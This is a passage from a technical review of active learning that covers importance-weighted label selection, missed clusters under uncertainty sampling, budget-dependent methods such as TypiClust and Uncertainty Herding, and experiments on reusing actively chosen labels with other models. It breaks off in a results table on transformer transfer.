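Every active strategy undersamples some cases because the number of labels fixes the average chance of selection. With 280 labels for 1,000 cases, that average is 28%, so if some cases have a higher chance, others must have a lower one.

A strategy that gives every case the same chance of being selected avoids this problem, and it need not be plain random sampling. Van Tulder (2012), in *Sample reusability in importance-weighted active learning*, the thesis behind the later paper, suggests quasi-random sampling, which spreads the labels more evenly and avoids accidental gaps. But he does not count it as active learning, and he expects any benefit to disappear as the sample grows.

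Having fewer labels from the region makes only some successors worse. Suppose a successor already classifies everything outside the region correctly, and inside it classifies correctly only the cases whose labels it has seen. It makes 45 errors on the 1,000 cases after active learning and 36 after random sampling, so the actively selected labels are not reusable. Although this successor is contrived, it is enough to disprove a claim about all successors.

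Suppose instead that the whole region belongs to one class and that one label is enough for the successor to learn this. Active learning supplies at least one label from the region in 99.5% of runs, so the nine missing labels make almost no difference. The successor also gains 144 labels near the boundary, and if those are useful to it, the actively chosen set is probably the better one.

The impossibility result therefore rules out a guarantee for every successor on every problem, but it doesn't establish how often reuse fails with the models people use. Van Tulder and Loog acknowledge this and suggest looking for conditions that predict reuse on most problems. The thesis also proposes letting several acquisition models choose the labels together when a project knows its successors in advance. That would take more labels than a single acquisition model needs, but possibly fewer than random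 sampling.

### Experiments with weighted labels

Van Tulder and Loog first built datasets on which reuse should fail. In one, four clusters lie along a line with the labels "+", "−", "+", "−" and hold 1%, 49%, 49% and 1% of the data. The acquisition model can place only one boundary, and the best position is between the two large clusters, which misclassifies both tiny ones. It therefore requests most of its labels near the middle. The successor, a support vector machine that can draw several boundaries, could classify all four clusters correctly if it had labels from the tiny ones. As predicted, it did worse with the chosen labels than with random ones, and the difference was largest for small samples.

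Another dataset tests the variance that the weights add. It has two dense clusters with 49.9% of the data each, surrounded by a sparse circle of outliers that have the opposite label from the nearest cluster. The successor was quadratic discriminant analysis, which models each class as a bell-shaped cloud and so reacts strongly to a distant point. These were its test errors:

| Unlabelled examples available | Weighted active learning | Random sampling |
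|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 6.1% |
| 500 | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 2.1% | 1.6% |

In many of the runs, a single outlier with a large weight had distorted the successor. Van Tulder and Loog had to tune the density of the circle to get this effect, and it did not occur with linear successors. The result is evidence that weights can do harm, but it does not reliably indicate how often they will.

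They also used four public datasets, with between 1,728 and 20,722 examples, and averaged over 100 random splits into training and test data. A linear model always chose the labels, and six kinds of successor learned from them. The outcome depended on the combination:

- On a set of handwritten Arabic words, one support vector machine did better with weighted active learning than with random labels, and another did about equally well. Both did much worse with labels from uncertainty sampling.
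- On data about mushrooms, weighted active learning roughly matched random sampling. Uncertainty sampling did much worse, possibly because it had missed a cluster.
- On simulated lung cancer data, quadratic discriminant analysis did worse with weighted active learning than with the other methods. Setting all the weights to 1 improved the result.

Removing the weights helped in quite a few other cases, but it made the labels less useful on the Arabic words. In the thesis, weighted labels also failed on a dataset of car evaluations, even when the successor was linear regression, the successor most like the acquisition model. Active learning saves labels by skipping near-duplicates, and this dataset has few of them because it contains every combination of features exactly once.

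Weighted active learning seemed to produce reusable labels more often than uncertainty sampling, with exceptions in both directions. Van Tulder and Loog published only some of their results, without a tally, so the experiments show that reuse can succeed or fail but not how often each happens.

### Conditions for reuse between two models

Van Tulder and Loog argue that two conditions are necessary to guarantee reuse for a particular pair of models on every problem.

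The acquisition model must be able to represent every rule that the successor can. This condition fails for the dataset with four clusters, because the successor can place several boundaries and the acquisition model only one. Even if both models have the same best rule, the labels may not be enough to reject the successor's additional rules.

The successor must also be able to represent the acquisition model's best rule. Suppose the best boundary is a curve, and the acquisition model can represent curves but the successor can represent only straight lines. The learner requests labels that identify the best curve, so those labels may be of little use for finding the best straight line.

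Together, the conditions require the acquisition model to be at least as flexible as the successor but to gain nothing from any extra flexibility. Meeting them guarantees only that both models would reach the same rule with unlimited labels. For a limited number of labels, van Tulder and Loog give a sufficient condition, which adds that the successor must be able to represent the intermediate rules the acquisition model passes through before reaching its final one. They admit that this comes close to requiring the two models to be the same. The arguments for the necessary conditions are informal, and a pair of models that violates them can still reuse labels successfully on many problems.

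The derivation of the sufficient condition includes a doubtful step, which treats the weighted error of a fitted rule as an unbiased estimate of that rule's true error. The one-line calculation holds for a rule fixed in advance, but a rule chosen because it has the lowest error on a sample will usually do worse on new data. The condition can be derived without this step. If all the successor's rules are also available to the acquisition model, and they include the acquisition model's rule with the lowest weighted error, both models will pick that rule, barring ties.

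### When correcting the bias makes a network worse

The difference between a fixed and a fitted rule is also central to the work of Farquhar and colleagues. They adapt importance weights to a pool, where the simple weight fails because the learner cannot pick the same example twice. Suppose the learner chooses M examples from a pool of N, and q is the probability with which it made its m-th choice. Their estimator, called LURE, gives that example the weight

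v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

The product (N − m + 1)q is the ratio of q to the probability under a random draw. If the ratio is 1, the weight is also 1. With N = 1,000 and M = 100, a first choice that was twice as likely as under a random draw gets a weight of 0.55, and one that was half as likely gets 1.90.

LURE is unbiased for a fixed model if every remaining example has some chance of selection. The usual loop violates this requirement because it always takes the top-scoring example. Farquhar and colleagues suggest turning the scores into probabilities, or picking at random in a small share of rounds. If the learner never selects from some group, LURE leaves out exactly that group's share of the loss. For example, if the missed group holds 5% of the data and the model gets all of it wrong, the estimated error rate is 5 percentage points too low.

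The correction lowered test loss for linear regression but not for neural networks. Farquhar and colleagues trained a network with about 80,000 parameters on images of handwritten digits. The weights removed the bias from its estimated loss without making the estimates more variable, but training with them made the network's test loss slightly worse and reduced its accuracy by a little more. In other versions of the experiment, including one with images of clothing, networks trained with the weights did about as well as those trained without them or slightly worse.

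Their explanation is that two biases partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss is lower than its true loss. Active learning picks hard examples, which raises the training loss. Suppose a network's true loss is 0.30, overfitting lowers the training loss to 0.20, and the hard examples raise it to 0.28. The weights remove the second effect and return the training loss to 0.20, further from the true loss. A straight line overfits little, so there is little bias to cancel. It also cannot fit every point, so the weights determine which points it fits best.

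Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, using a kind of network that favours simple functions when labels are scarce. They checked on nine regression datasets, with 40 runs each, that LURE removed the bias and that these networks overfitted less than a standard alternative. They report that on at least some of the datasets the bias from active learning was much larger than the bias from overfitting, so the correction should have helped, but it had almost no effect.

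Murray and colleagues propose that the weights reduce bias but add variance, and that the two effects cancel. They also reject the idea that overfitting can offset the bias from active learning, because error due to variance always adds to the total. They think the correction helps linear models because a few labels are enough to determine such models, so the weights add little variance. They offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it. They also note that Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with linear regression chose examples much more deterministically, which makes the two sets of results harder to compare. The companion paper, *Depth Uncertainty Networks for Active Learning* (2021), uses LURE only to measure overfitting, not to train.

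Neither explanation is settled, but in both papers correcting the bias did not improve the trained networks. The case for using the weights to evaluate a model is stronger. Farquhar and colleagues recommend them for estimating a finished model's error from actively chosen test examples, because evaluation involves no overfitting for the bias to offset. The weights can also reduce variance in this use. If the learner could choose examples with probabilities proportional to their losses, LURE would give the pool's average loss exactly, but the learner does not know those losses in advance.

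A learner can also keep the random selection and drop the weights. *On weighted uncertainty sampling in active learning* (Jethava, 2019) selects examples with probability roughly proportional to their entropy. With two classes, an example classified with 99% confidence is then about one-twelfth as likely to be selected as one on the decision boundary, whereas strict uncertainty sampling would keep skipping it.

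He compared the methods on 22 datasets, starting from 100 labels with equal numbers from the largest and smallest classes, so that the seed set did not reflect the pool. After 900 more labels, strict uncertainty sampling was less accurate than random sampling on seven datasets. On one of them, its accuracy was 55.4%, compared with 69.5% for random sampling. Selection in proportion to entropy reached 69.4% on that dataset and was at most 0.4 points below random sampling on any dataset. A third method took the most uncertain examples but replaced 5% of its choices with random ones. It reached 59.8% on the same dataset, so giving every example a small chance of selection was not enough to make up for the poor start.

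## Experiments on regions that uncertainty sampling misses

Accuracy does not show whether a classifier's errors are scattered or concentrated in one group that the learner never sampled. Text classification researchers use two more informative measures, recall and precision. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of the documents it selects that are relevant. A classifier that misses a large cluster of relevant documents can have high precision, but its recall will be low.

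### Missed clusters in news text

Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006) named the missed cluster effect in *Performance thresholding in practical text classification*. They found that after 100 rounds of active learning, about a third of the relevant documents in a Reuters news collection were in missed clusters. They wanted to know which categories a classifier had learned well enough to use, and they gave evidence that no general and efficient method can remove the bias and answer that question.

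In *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*, Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen (2007) tested uncertainty sampling on 43 categories of RCV1, a collection of Reuters stories. The categories covered between 0.004% and 47% of the stories. For each category, they trained a linear support vector machine on five relevant and five irrelevant documents, then ran 200 rounds of uncertainty sampling. In the 39 categories where recall was above zero, precision averaged 90% and recall 48%.

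For the category GVIO, which covers wars and civil wars, recall was 54%, compared with 77% for a classifier trained on all the labels. Missed clusters may not explain the whole gap, because a classifier trained on few relevant examples may also reject relevant examples from clusters that its training set covers. The experiment also didn't test an equal number of random labels, which might have produced even lower recall.

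Their remedy restricts the learner to documents that share vocabulary with those already labelled. After 50 ordinary rounds, a program finds the 100 terms whose frequency differs most between labelled and unlabelled documents. It keeps the ten that appear in closest to half of the labelled documents. The learner then requests labels for the documents it is most uncertain about among those that contain at least one of the ten terms. The program picks new terms after each round. This can work because clusters in the same category often share some words. For example, reports of two wars might name different places but both mention troops.

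In GVIO, relevant documents were about 15 times as common in this restricted set as in the whole unlabelled pool, and the classifier had wrongly rejected most of them. The remedy raised recall from 54% to about 69%, while precision fell from 83% to about 76%. But over all 43 categories, the average relative gain in recall was only 5.1%, and recall in the rarest categories did not improve. In one of these, ordinary active learning had ended with only the five relevant documents it started with, and the remedy found one more. The restriction also excludes any cluster that contains none of the ten terms.

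### Missed classes in named-entity recognition

A learner can also overlook a whole class. This is easier to test than missing a cluster, because experimenters usually know which classes exist but not which clusters do. Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009) tested it in *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning* on named-entity recognition, the task of marking names and similar expressions in text. Each corpus had a common class of names and a rarer one. The learner started with 20 labelled sentences, then requested labels for either single tokens (roughly words) or whole sentences.

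They built one corpus to make the problem likely, and started the learner with sentences from it that contained no names of either class. In single runs, the learner missed the rarer class until it had labels for more than 4,000 tokens, or almost 30,000 when it selected whole sentences. During that time it confidently misclassified the rarer names. Eventually it selected a few by accident, because it misclassified them as uncertain cases of the common class, and then it learned the rarer class quickly.

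This learner recovered, unlike the one in the four-group example. But a project that selected sentences and stopped at 25,000 tokens would have ended with a classifier that did reasonably well on one class and had not learned the other.

Selecting sentences worked better on two ordinary corpora, where a sentence selected for its common names often also contained a rarer one. Tomanek and colleagues call this co-selection. The last column of the table covers seed sets without the rarer class.

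| Corpus | Common-class tokens per rarer-class token | Sentences with a common name that also have a rarer one | Sentence selection on the rarer class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built for the test | 9.4 | 0% | worse than random |
| Biomedical | 4.4 | 26% | about equal to random |
| Newswire | 1.1 | 31% | much better than random |

Class balance also improves down the table, so co-selection may not explain the whole pattern. In a second comparison, on the biomedical corpus, selecting single tokens still delayed learning of the rarer class. But this comparison is also imperfect, because the learner used a different kind of classifier for tokens than for sentences.

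### Do support vector machines explore without being told to?

Some researchers hoped that a suitable support vector machine would remove the need for a separate exploration step. Whether it can depends on the kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are. The machine scores a new example by adding its similarities to labelled examples of one class, subtracting its similarities to those of the other, and adding a constant.

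With a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, similarity falls towards zero with distance, so an example far from every labeled example gets a score close to the classifier's constant term. If that constant is near zero, the example looks uncertain and the learner will query its label. With a polynomial kernel, scores usually grow with distance, so faraway examples look certain.

*Investigating Exploratory Capabilities of Uncertainty Sampling using SVMs in Active Learning* (Lang, Kottke and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a learner finds a cluster in which it has no initial labels. The data had three clusters, two of which belonged to the same class. The learner started with one label from each class, so one cluster had none, and then requested 50 more labels. The table gives the share of 200 runs in which it found the cluster that started without a label. Each range covers three datasets with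 different amounts of overlap between clusters.

| Kernel | Best settings | Mediocre settings |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 100% | 100% |
| RBF | 100% | 56–64% |
| Sigmoid | 7–22% | 82–98% |
| Polynomial | 0–23% | 49–67% |

For comparison, 50 random labels would find even a cluster with a tenth of the data in 99.5% of runs.

With mediocre settings, two kernels found the cluster more often but fit the boundary less well. Lang and colleagues attribute the extra discoveries to imprecise refinement of the boundary, which happens to look like exploration. The perfect scores came under favorable conditions, because round clusters suit the RBF and Laplacian kernels and the researchers found the best settings with 50 extra labels that a real project would not have at the start.

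The advantage was less consistent on four real datasets, even with the best settings. On two of them, random sampling beat uncertainty sampling with every kernel except the Laplacian. On the other two, random sampling was ahead at first, but uncertainty sampling later caught up or overtook it. Lang and colleagues conclude that choosing a support vector machine does not replace a dedicated exploration step.

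*Exploration Techniques in Active Learning in Classification* (Kuchling, 2024) tests uncertainty sampling on the Iris data, a standard set of flower measurements with three classes. After three random labels and eight uncertainty queries, the model made confident predictions in a region that belonged to a class missing from its labeled examples. Kuchling suggests adding an artificial point with a made-up class in an unexplored area, retraining the model, and requesting a label for the real example most likely to belong to that class.

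### When uncertainty sampling wins

Uncertainty sampling still often beats random sampling, and sometimes beats methods designed to avoid sampling bias. In the thesis *Skewed Selective Acquisition*, Flesher-Clark (2022) compared it with three such methods on 15 two-class datasets. Uncertainty sampling produced the most biased labelled sets but also the best classifiers. The classifiers from hierarchical sampling, which draws random examples from clusters, were only marginally worse.

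In one comparison in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), margin and least-confidence sampling both reached 63.4% accuracy, against 61.9% for random sampling. Mussmann and Liang also cite three papers from 2000 to 2017 in which a classifier trained on selected examples made fewer errors than one trained on all the data.

These results are compatible with missed clusters. Flesher-Clark measured bias as a change in the proportions of the two classes. A labelled set with extra examples of a rare class counts as biased by this measure but may well be more useful than a random set. A missed cluster is a different problem, because a labelled set can have balanced classes and still contain nothing from that cluster.

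The seed set explains part of the difference between good and bad results. Lewis and Gale gave their learner three titles known to belong to each topic, and it did well. Tomanek and colleagues found that the learner did best on the rarer class when the seed set contained many names from that class.

A small seed set is also more likely to be good enough for a class with only one cluster, since each separate cluster needs a seed of its own or a later query that happens to land in it.

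A random seed set is less likely to contain a rare class, but once the learner has found the class, it can collect examples much faster than random sampling would. In the corpus that Tomanek and colleagues built, only about one token in 170 belonged to the rarer class. Averaged over ten runs, actively selecting single tokens beat random selection on that class with every type of seed set, even those that could delay its discovery by thousands of tokens.

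### Why small budgets favour typical examples

Which examples are best to label also depends on the labeling budget. In *Active Learning on a Budget*, Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) argue for labeling typical examples when the budget is small and unusual ones when it is large.

Their model divides the data into an easy region, with a share p, and a hard region, and assumes that the learner learns each one separately. With m random labels, the error is

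p · E(pm) + (1 − p) · E(α(1 − p)m),

where E(n) is the error in the easy region after n labels there, and α is how much a label in the hard region is worth compared with one in the easy region. In their example, E(n) = e⁻ⁿ, p = 0.8 and α = 0.1.

An extra label then lowers the error at a rate of 0.8e^(−0.8m) in the easy region and 0.02e^(−0.02m) in the hard region. At m = 1 these rates are 0.36 and 0.02, so the easy region is the better choice. At m = 10 they are 0.0003 and 0.016, so the hard region is better. The two rates are equal at about m = 4.7. A learner with a smaller budget does best to accept a high error in the hard region, even though that region holds a fifth of the data.

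TypiClust, the method that Hacohen and colleagues built on this idea, needs no seed set:

1. A network learns features from the unlabelled images by self-supervision, which means training on a task that needs no human labels.
2. A program groups the images into as many clusters as there will be labels after the current round.
3. From the largest clusters without a label, it requests the most typical image, the one with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours.

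The experiments used standard image datasets and added between one and ten labels per class in each round. The older methods, including the three uncertainty scores, did about as well as random sampling or worse, and TypiClust did much better. It still led when it started from a random seed set, so its lead did not come only from a better initial set. It also led on a dataset with unbalanced classes when labels were scarce, but fell behind when they were plentiful.

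Hard examples seem to be a poor choice for the first labels, even when a well-trained model identifies them. Hacohen and colleagues trained a network on all of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used its margins to choose examples for a new learner. The new learner did even worse than with ordinary uncertainty sampling. This result counts against the common explanation that uncertainty sampling fails at small budgets because a model with few labels judges its own uncertainty badly.

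The test is not fully conclusive. A model trained on ten labels should be unsure about nearly every example, but the second network's probabilities do not reflect this. If they did, uncertainty would hardly distinguish one example from another, and the learner would need another criterion for choosing examples.

TypiClust is not guaranteed to sample every group, because it starts with the largest clusters. It may not sample a small group for many rounds, or it may put that group in the same cluster as a larger group with a different label.

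### Methods that adapt to the budget

A project that knows its budget still has to work out whether that budget is small or large for its data. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) proposes SelectAL, which decides this by retraining the model many times. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, tried to reproduce SelectAL without access to the original code, but got inconsistent answers and much worse results than its developers had reported.

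Their own method changes gradually instead of switching. It picks examples one at a time to maximise

(1/N) Σ U(xₙ) · max k(xₙ, x′),

where the sum runs over the N examples in the pool, U is the model's uncertainty about an example, and k measures its similarity to a selected example x′. The maximum picks out the most similar selected example. A candidate therefore scores well if it resembles many uncertain examples that no earlier choice resembles.

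With few labels, the program adjusts the model's confidence to match its accuracy on labelled examples held back from training. A poor model then becomes almost equally unsure about everything, so U hardly varies and the method spreads its choices over the data. As labels accumulate, the program narrows the range over which two examples count as similar. Each chosen example then covers little besides itself, and the method becomes uncertainty sampling.

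The table gives the average difference from random sampling, in percentage points of accuracy. MaxHerding is the same method without the uncertainty term.

| Method | CIFAR-10: low / high budget | DomainNet: low / high budget | ImageNet: low / high budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −0.4 / +2.5 | +1.0 / +1.5 | +1.8 / +0.9 |
| TypiClust | +3.7 / −0.8 | +3.1 / −3.2 | +4.9 / −9.9 |
| MaxHerding | +5.0 / +0.1 | +6.2 / +1.0 | +10.6 / −1.2 |
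| Uncertainty Herding | +5.5 / +3.0 | +7.4 / +2.3 | +11.2 / +2.0 |

Bae and colleagues set the boundary between low and high budgets by hand, so the table is better evidence of how much a mismatch hurts performance than of where the switch occurs. Their method may also still undervalue a missed cluster. The program adjusts the model's confidence using labelled examples, none of which come from that cluster, so the model could remain too confident there and U could remain too low.

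*A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) divides active learning into three phases. On CIFAR-100, typical examples worked best up to about 5,000 labels (50 per class), with TypiClust about two points ahead. Widely spread examples then worked best up to about 25,000 labels, and uncertain ones after that. A "low" budget can therefore be more labels than many projects ever collect.

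The middle phase is less well supported than the other two. Core-set, a standard method for selecting spread-out examples, did worse than random sampling at every budget that Bae and colleagues tested, but it did slightly better than margin sampling in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*.

The theory of Machnio and colleagues also assumes that every region of the data eventually has some chance of being queried. A learner that always picks the most uncertain example can violate this assumption when it misses a cluster, so the theory does not explain how such a learner would recover.

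### Whether pretrained representations have reduced the problem

A pretrained model has already learned features from a lot of other data. If those features place similar examples close together, a learner can spread its first labels over the main groups before it has learned any of the classes, and one label may be enough for it to classify a whole group.

Some evidence suggests that this helps with images. Machnio and colleagues found that self-supervised features shorten the first phase, so uncertain examples become useful sooner. In the table above, margin sampling beat random sampling at low budgets on DomainNet and ImageNet, where the models were pretrained, but not on CIFAR-10, where the model was not pretrained. The datasets differ in other ways, so pretraining may not be the whole reason. Margin sampling's gains of one to two points were much smaller than the 7.4 and 11.2 points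 from Uncertainty Herding.

Recent work therefore uses pretrained features to choose examples as well as to classify them. *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (2026) uses features from large pretrained models to select the first batch. In *From Cold Start to Active Learning* (2026), selecting the first batch by clustering medical scans worked as well as random selection or slightly better, and gave more consistent results.

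The choice of examples still depends on the budget. The method in *Low-Budget Active Learning through Entropic Optimal Transport* (2026) chooses examples that represent the pool. Its results were strongest at very small budgets and less consistent at larger ones, and they depended on good features. *Fermat ProbCover* (2026) warns that many uncertainty-based methods may fail to beat random sampling when labels are scarce.

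Pretraining can't help much with a group that the pretrained features don't separate from its neighbours. If the pretrained model gives similar features to two kinds of image that need different labels, the learner may request a label for one typical image and apply it to both kinds. The rarer kind is then a missed cluster, even though the labelled images seem to cover the whole pool.

The experiments by Hacohen, Bae, Machnio and their colleagues might not reveal such a group. They all use images and mainly measure overall accuracy, which drops by at most one point if a method misses a group with 1% of the data. The recall figures for news text are more direct evidence of missed clusters, but they come from linear classifiers that used word frequencies, so they cannot show how often a pretrained language model would miss the same clusters.

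## Experiments that train a second model on labels chosen by a first

Labels chosen by one model might still work for most other models people train, even if no chosen set can suit every later model, as van Tulder and Loog argue. Researchers have tested this since 1994, usually with a simulation. They take a dataset with known labels, let one model choose which labels to reveal, train a different model on them, and compare the result with training on randomly selected examples.

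### Early results in both directions

In *Heterogeneous Uncertainty Sampling for Supervised Learning*, Lewis and Catlett (1994) tried to save computing time by using a fast probabilistic classifier to choose the training texts for a decision tree, which classifies by a series of tests, such as whether a text contains a particular word. The tree did better when trained on the chosen texts than on random ones.

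Ten years later, Baldridge and Osborne (2004) got the opposite result on parse selection, in which a model picks the right grammatical analysis of a sentence from those a grammar allows. According to *Active Learning for Text Classification with Reusability* (Hu, Mac Namee and Delany, 2015), an ensemble of models chose the sentences to label, and training another model on them worked less well than training it on randomly sampled sentences.

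Tomanek and Morik (2011), in *Inspecting Sample Reusability for Active Learning*, cite a 2001 study by Hwa that reported successful reuse in statistical parsing, so grammar does not fully explain why reuse failed in other early tests. Each of these tests covered a narrow setting, and differences in the task, the models or the way of choosing examples could have caused the disagreement.

### A measure of reuse between two models

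Tomanek and Morik compared naive Bayes, logistic regression, decision trees and linear support vector machines on five classification datasets. Each classifier chose labels for itself and for the other three, which gives 12 transfers between different classifiers per dataset and 60 in all. Each run stopped at 150 labels, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

They also tested named-entity recognition on two collections of text with five kinds of model, which gave 40 transfers. The acquisition model chose 20 sentences at a time until the labelled set reached 50,000 tokens.

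Their measure, REU, uses the area under the learning curve, which plots a model's performance against the number of labels. For a given successor,

REU = (A_foreign − A_random) / (A_self − A_random) − 1,

where A_foreign is the area when another model chose the labels, A_self the area when the successor chose its own, and A_random the area with random labels.

Suppose a model averages 80% accuracy along the learning curve with randomly chosen labels, 84% with its own choices and 83% with another model's choices. REU is 3/4 − 1 = −0.25, so the transfer lost a quarter of the gain from active learning. A score of 0 means the other model's choices were as good as the model's own, and a score below −1 normally means they were worse than randomly chosen labels.

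| Dataset | Transfers | REU of −1 or less | REU of 0 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Nursery | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Segment | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Sick | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| MUC7 (names) | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| PBgene (gene names) | 20 | 4 | 0 |

By this measure, the labels were reusable in 45 of the 60 classification transfers and 36 of the 40 named-entity recognition transfers. More than half of the classification failures were on the Segment dataset, where the labels chosen by naive Bayes and by the support vector machine failed with every other model. All four failures on gene names had naive Bayes as the successor.

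In 14 of Tomanek and Morik's 100 transfers, a model trained on examples chosen by another model did at least as well as it did on examples it chose itself. They had expected a model's own choices to work best.

The most negative scores, the lowest of which was −4.35, are hard to interpret. If a model gains only half a point over random labels from its own choices, a one-point loss from transferred labels gives a score of −3. The measure is also misleading when a model's own choices are worse than random labels. With averages of 80% for random labels, 79% for the model's own choices and 81% for another model's, REU is 1/(−1) − 1 = −2, even though the transferred labels beat random ones. Some of the 15 failures could be of this kind, but the scores alone are not enough to tell.

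Later authors disagree about what these results show. Hu and colleagues summarise them as evidence that labels are generally reusable, but van Tulder and Loog, in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, call them inconclusive. Both descriptions fit the scores, since most transfers succeeded but Tomanek and Morik found no pair of models that could be relied on across datasets and no property that predicted success.

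Most transfers succeed, but a team can't tell from that alone whether its own will. For example, logistic regression did almost as well with labels chosen by naive Bayes as with its own on the Car, Mushroom and Nursery data, but it lost 90% of the gain on the Sick data and scored −2.04 on Segment.

### Text classifiers that generalise differently

Hu and colleagues looked for clearer guidance in text classification. They used seven datasets of 1,000 to 2,000 documents, each with two classes of similar size, such as spam and ordinary email. Their models were naive Bayes, a linear support vector machine and a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a document the most common class among the five most similar labelled documents. Each run started from a seed set of ten documents picked by clustering and went up to 500 labels.

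The table shows the number of datasets on which a successor model had a smaller area under the learning curve with the transferred labels than with randomly selected ones.

| Model that chose the labels | Naive Bayes as successor | Support vector machine as successor | Nearest neighbours as successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | – | 2 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Support vector machine | 1 of 7 | – | 4 of 7 |
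| Nearest neighbours | 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 | – |

Transfers between naive Bayes and the support vector machine failed in 3 of 14 cases, one of them by a negligible amount. Transfers to or from the nearest-neighbour classifier failed in 18 of 28. The largest loss, on newsgroup posts about cars and motorcycles, was about four percentage points of accuracy, averaged over the learning curve.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to how the models learn. Naive Bayes and the support vector machine use all the labels to fit one rule for the whole collection, so a label near the boundary can affect predictions far away. A nearest-neighbour classifier instead relies on labelled documents close to each new document, and a set chosen to refine one boundary may not include any.

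They recommend choosing labels with a support vector machine if the successor is unknown. Their ranking includes cases in which the support vector machine chose labels for itself, but the advice also holds for transfers alone. Its labels still failed in 5 of 14 transfers, compared with 8 of 14 for each of the other two models. If the successor is known, they recommend choosing labels with the same kind of model, which gave the best result in 17 of 21 cases.

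### Every pairing of three text classifiers

Lowell and colleagues extended these tests to neural networks. Besides a support vector machine, they used a convolutional network (CNN), which detects short runs of words, and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. They used each model to select a set of labels and trained all three models on each set.

They chose texts by uncertainty sampling, with a committee of ten models trained on different resamples of the labels, or with BALD, which works only for the neural networks. BALD classifies each text several times, switching off different random parts of the network each time, and selects the texts on which the answers vary most.

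Lowell and colleagues reported accuracy after labelling 10% and 20% of the pool, averaged over ten runs. This produced 64 comparisons with random sampling in which a model learned from its own choices and 128 in which it learned from another model's. Active learning won 60.9% of the same-model comparisons but only 37.5% of the transfers. The gap appears on all four datasets, although it is small for movie reviews:

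| Dataset | Wins over random with the same model | Wins over random after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity (fact or opinion) | 16 of 16 | 19 of 32 |
| Customer reviews | 10 of 16 | 10 of 32 |
| TREC (six types of question) | 7 of 16 | 8 of 32 |
| Movie reviews | 6 of 16 | 11 of 32 |
| Total | 39 of 64 | 48 of 128 |

These counts don't reflect the size of the differences. Compared with random sampling, active learning raised accuracy by an average of about 0.1 points with the same model and lowered it by about 0.7 points after transfer. That average loss is small, but the worst transfer lost 8.9 points, while none gained more than 1.9.

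The LSTM was slightly less accurate at classifying movie reviews when it was trained on labels that the support vector machine had chosen by uncertainty than when it was trained on random labels. With 20% of the pool labelled, its accuracy was 65.1%, compared with 67.2% for random labels. The same uncertainty-chosen labels had raised the support vector machine's own accuracy from 68.2% to 69.0%.

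The worst loss was on customer reviews, where the CNN reached 74.1% accuracy with random labels but only 65.2% with labels chosen by a committee of LSTMs. Always predicting the larger class would give about 64%, so the CNN had learned very little from the committee's labels. Those labels were also worse than random ones for the LSTM, but by a smaller margin (65.4% against 68.0%).

The published accuracies can be used to separate poor label choices from poor transfer. In 39 cases, the chosen labels helped the model that chose them. Training two successor models on each of these label sets gave 78 transfers, of which 39 (50%) beat random sampling. When the labels had not helped the model that chose them, only 9 of 50 transfers (18%) did so.

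So part of the low success rate comes from labels that were not good for any model, but even labels that had proved useful transferred only half the time. These percentages are rough because many of the comparisons share the same random baseline and some of the differences are tiny.

Lowell and colleagues at first could not reproduce some published findings, and they traced much of the discrepancy to which pretrained word vectors they had used to initialise the networks. Practitioners on a live project would have no reason to expect this choice to determine whether active learning helps.

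### Why labels for names transfer better

In named-entity recognition, Lowell and colleagues found that active selection beat random sampling in 15 of 16 transfers and tied with it in the other. They used a conditional random field, which chooses the tags for a whole sentence together from hand-designed features and word vectors, and a neural network that learns its features. They scored both by F1, which combines precision and recall.

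The gains were mostly modest. On OntoNotes, a mixed collection of news, conversation and web text, the conditional random field scored 73.8 when trained on labels for a random 10% of the pool. It scored 75.5 with labels it chose itself and 75.4 with labels the neural network chose by uncertainty, so almost all of the gain remained when a different model chose the labels.

One likely reason is co-selection, the effect that helped Tomanek and colleagues' learner find rare classes of names. A model may pick a sentence because of one difficult name, but the annotator labels every other word in it too, so a second model that finds different words difficult can still learn from it. In classification, each chosen text gets only one label.

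The sentences that different models select for labelling may also overlap more. Many sentences contain few or no names, and a random sample includes some of them, whereas almost any competent model would select sentences with names instead. A set of movie reviews with two equal classes has no comparable group that every model would skip.

These experiments don't directly test either explanation. A simpler possibility is that the chosen sentences were longer and so carried more labels. Lowell and colleagues reduced this risk for uncertainty sampling by adjusting each sentence's score for its length. Tomanek and Morik measured labeling effort in tokens, and their transfers mostly succeeded too, so sentence length alone is unlikely to explain the result.

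### Transfer between pretrained language models

Lowell and colleagues' networks started with ready-made word vectors but had to learn almost everything else from the labels. In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three pretrained language models. All three are transformers, like most current language models, but they are far smaller than the models used in today's chatbots.

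The experiments used four text classification datasets and selected examples by entropy, core-set or BADGE, which combines uncertainty and variety. BADGE estimates how each example would change the model if its predicted label were correct, then selects a batch of examples whose effects are large and different from one another.

Each of the 72 combinations of dataset, method and pair of models had 20 runs with different seed sets. Each run added 50 labels at a time, up to 1,500. The outcome was the difference in area under the F1 curve between chosen and random labels. The counts below separate the statistically significant differences from the rest.

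| | Better than random | No clear difference | Worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, whole curve | 40 of 72 | 15 | 17 |
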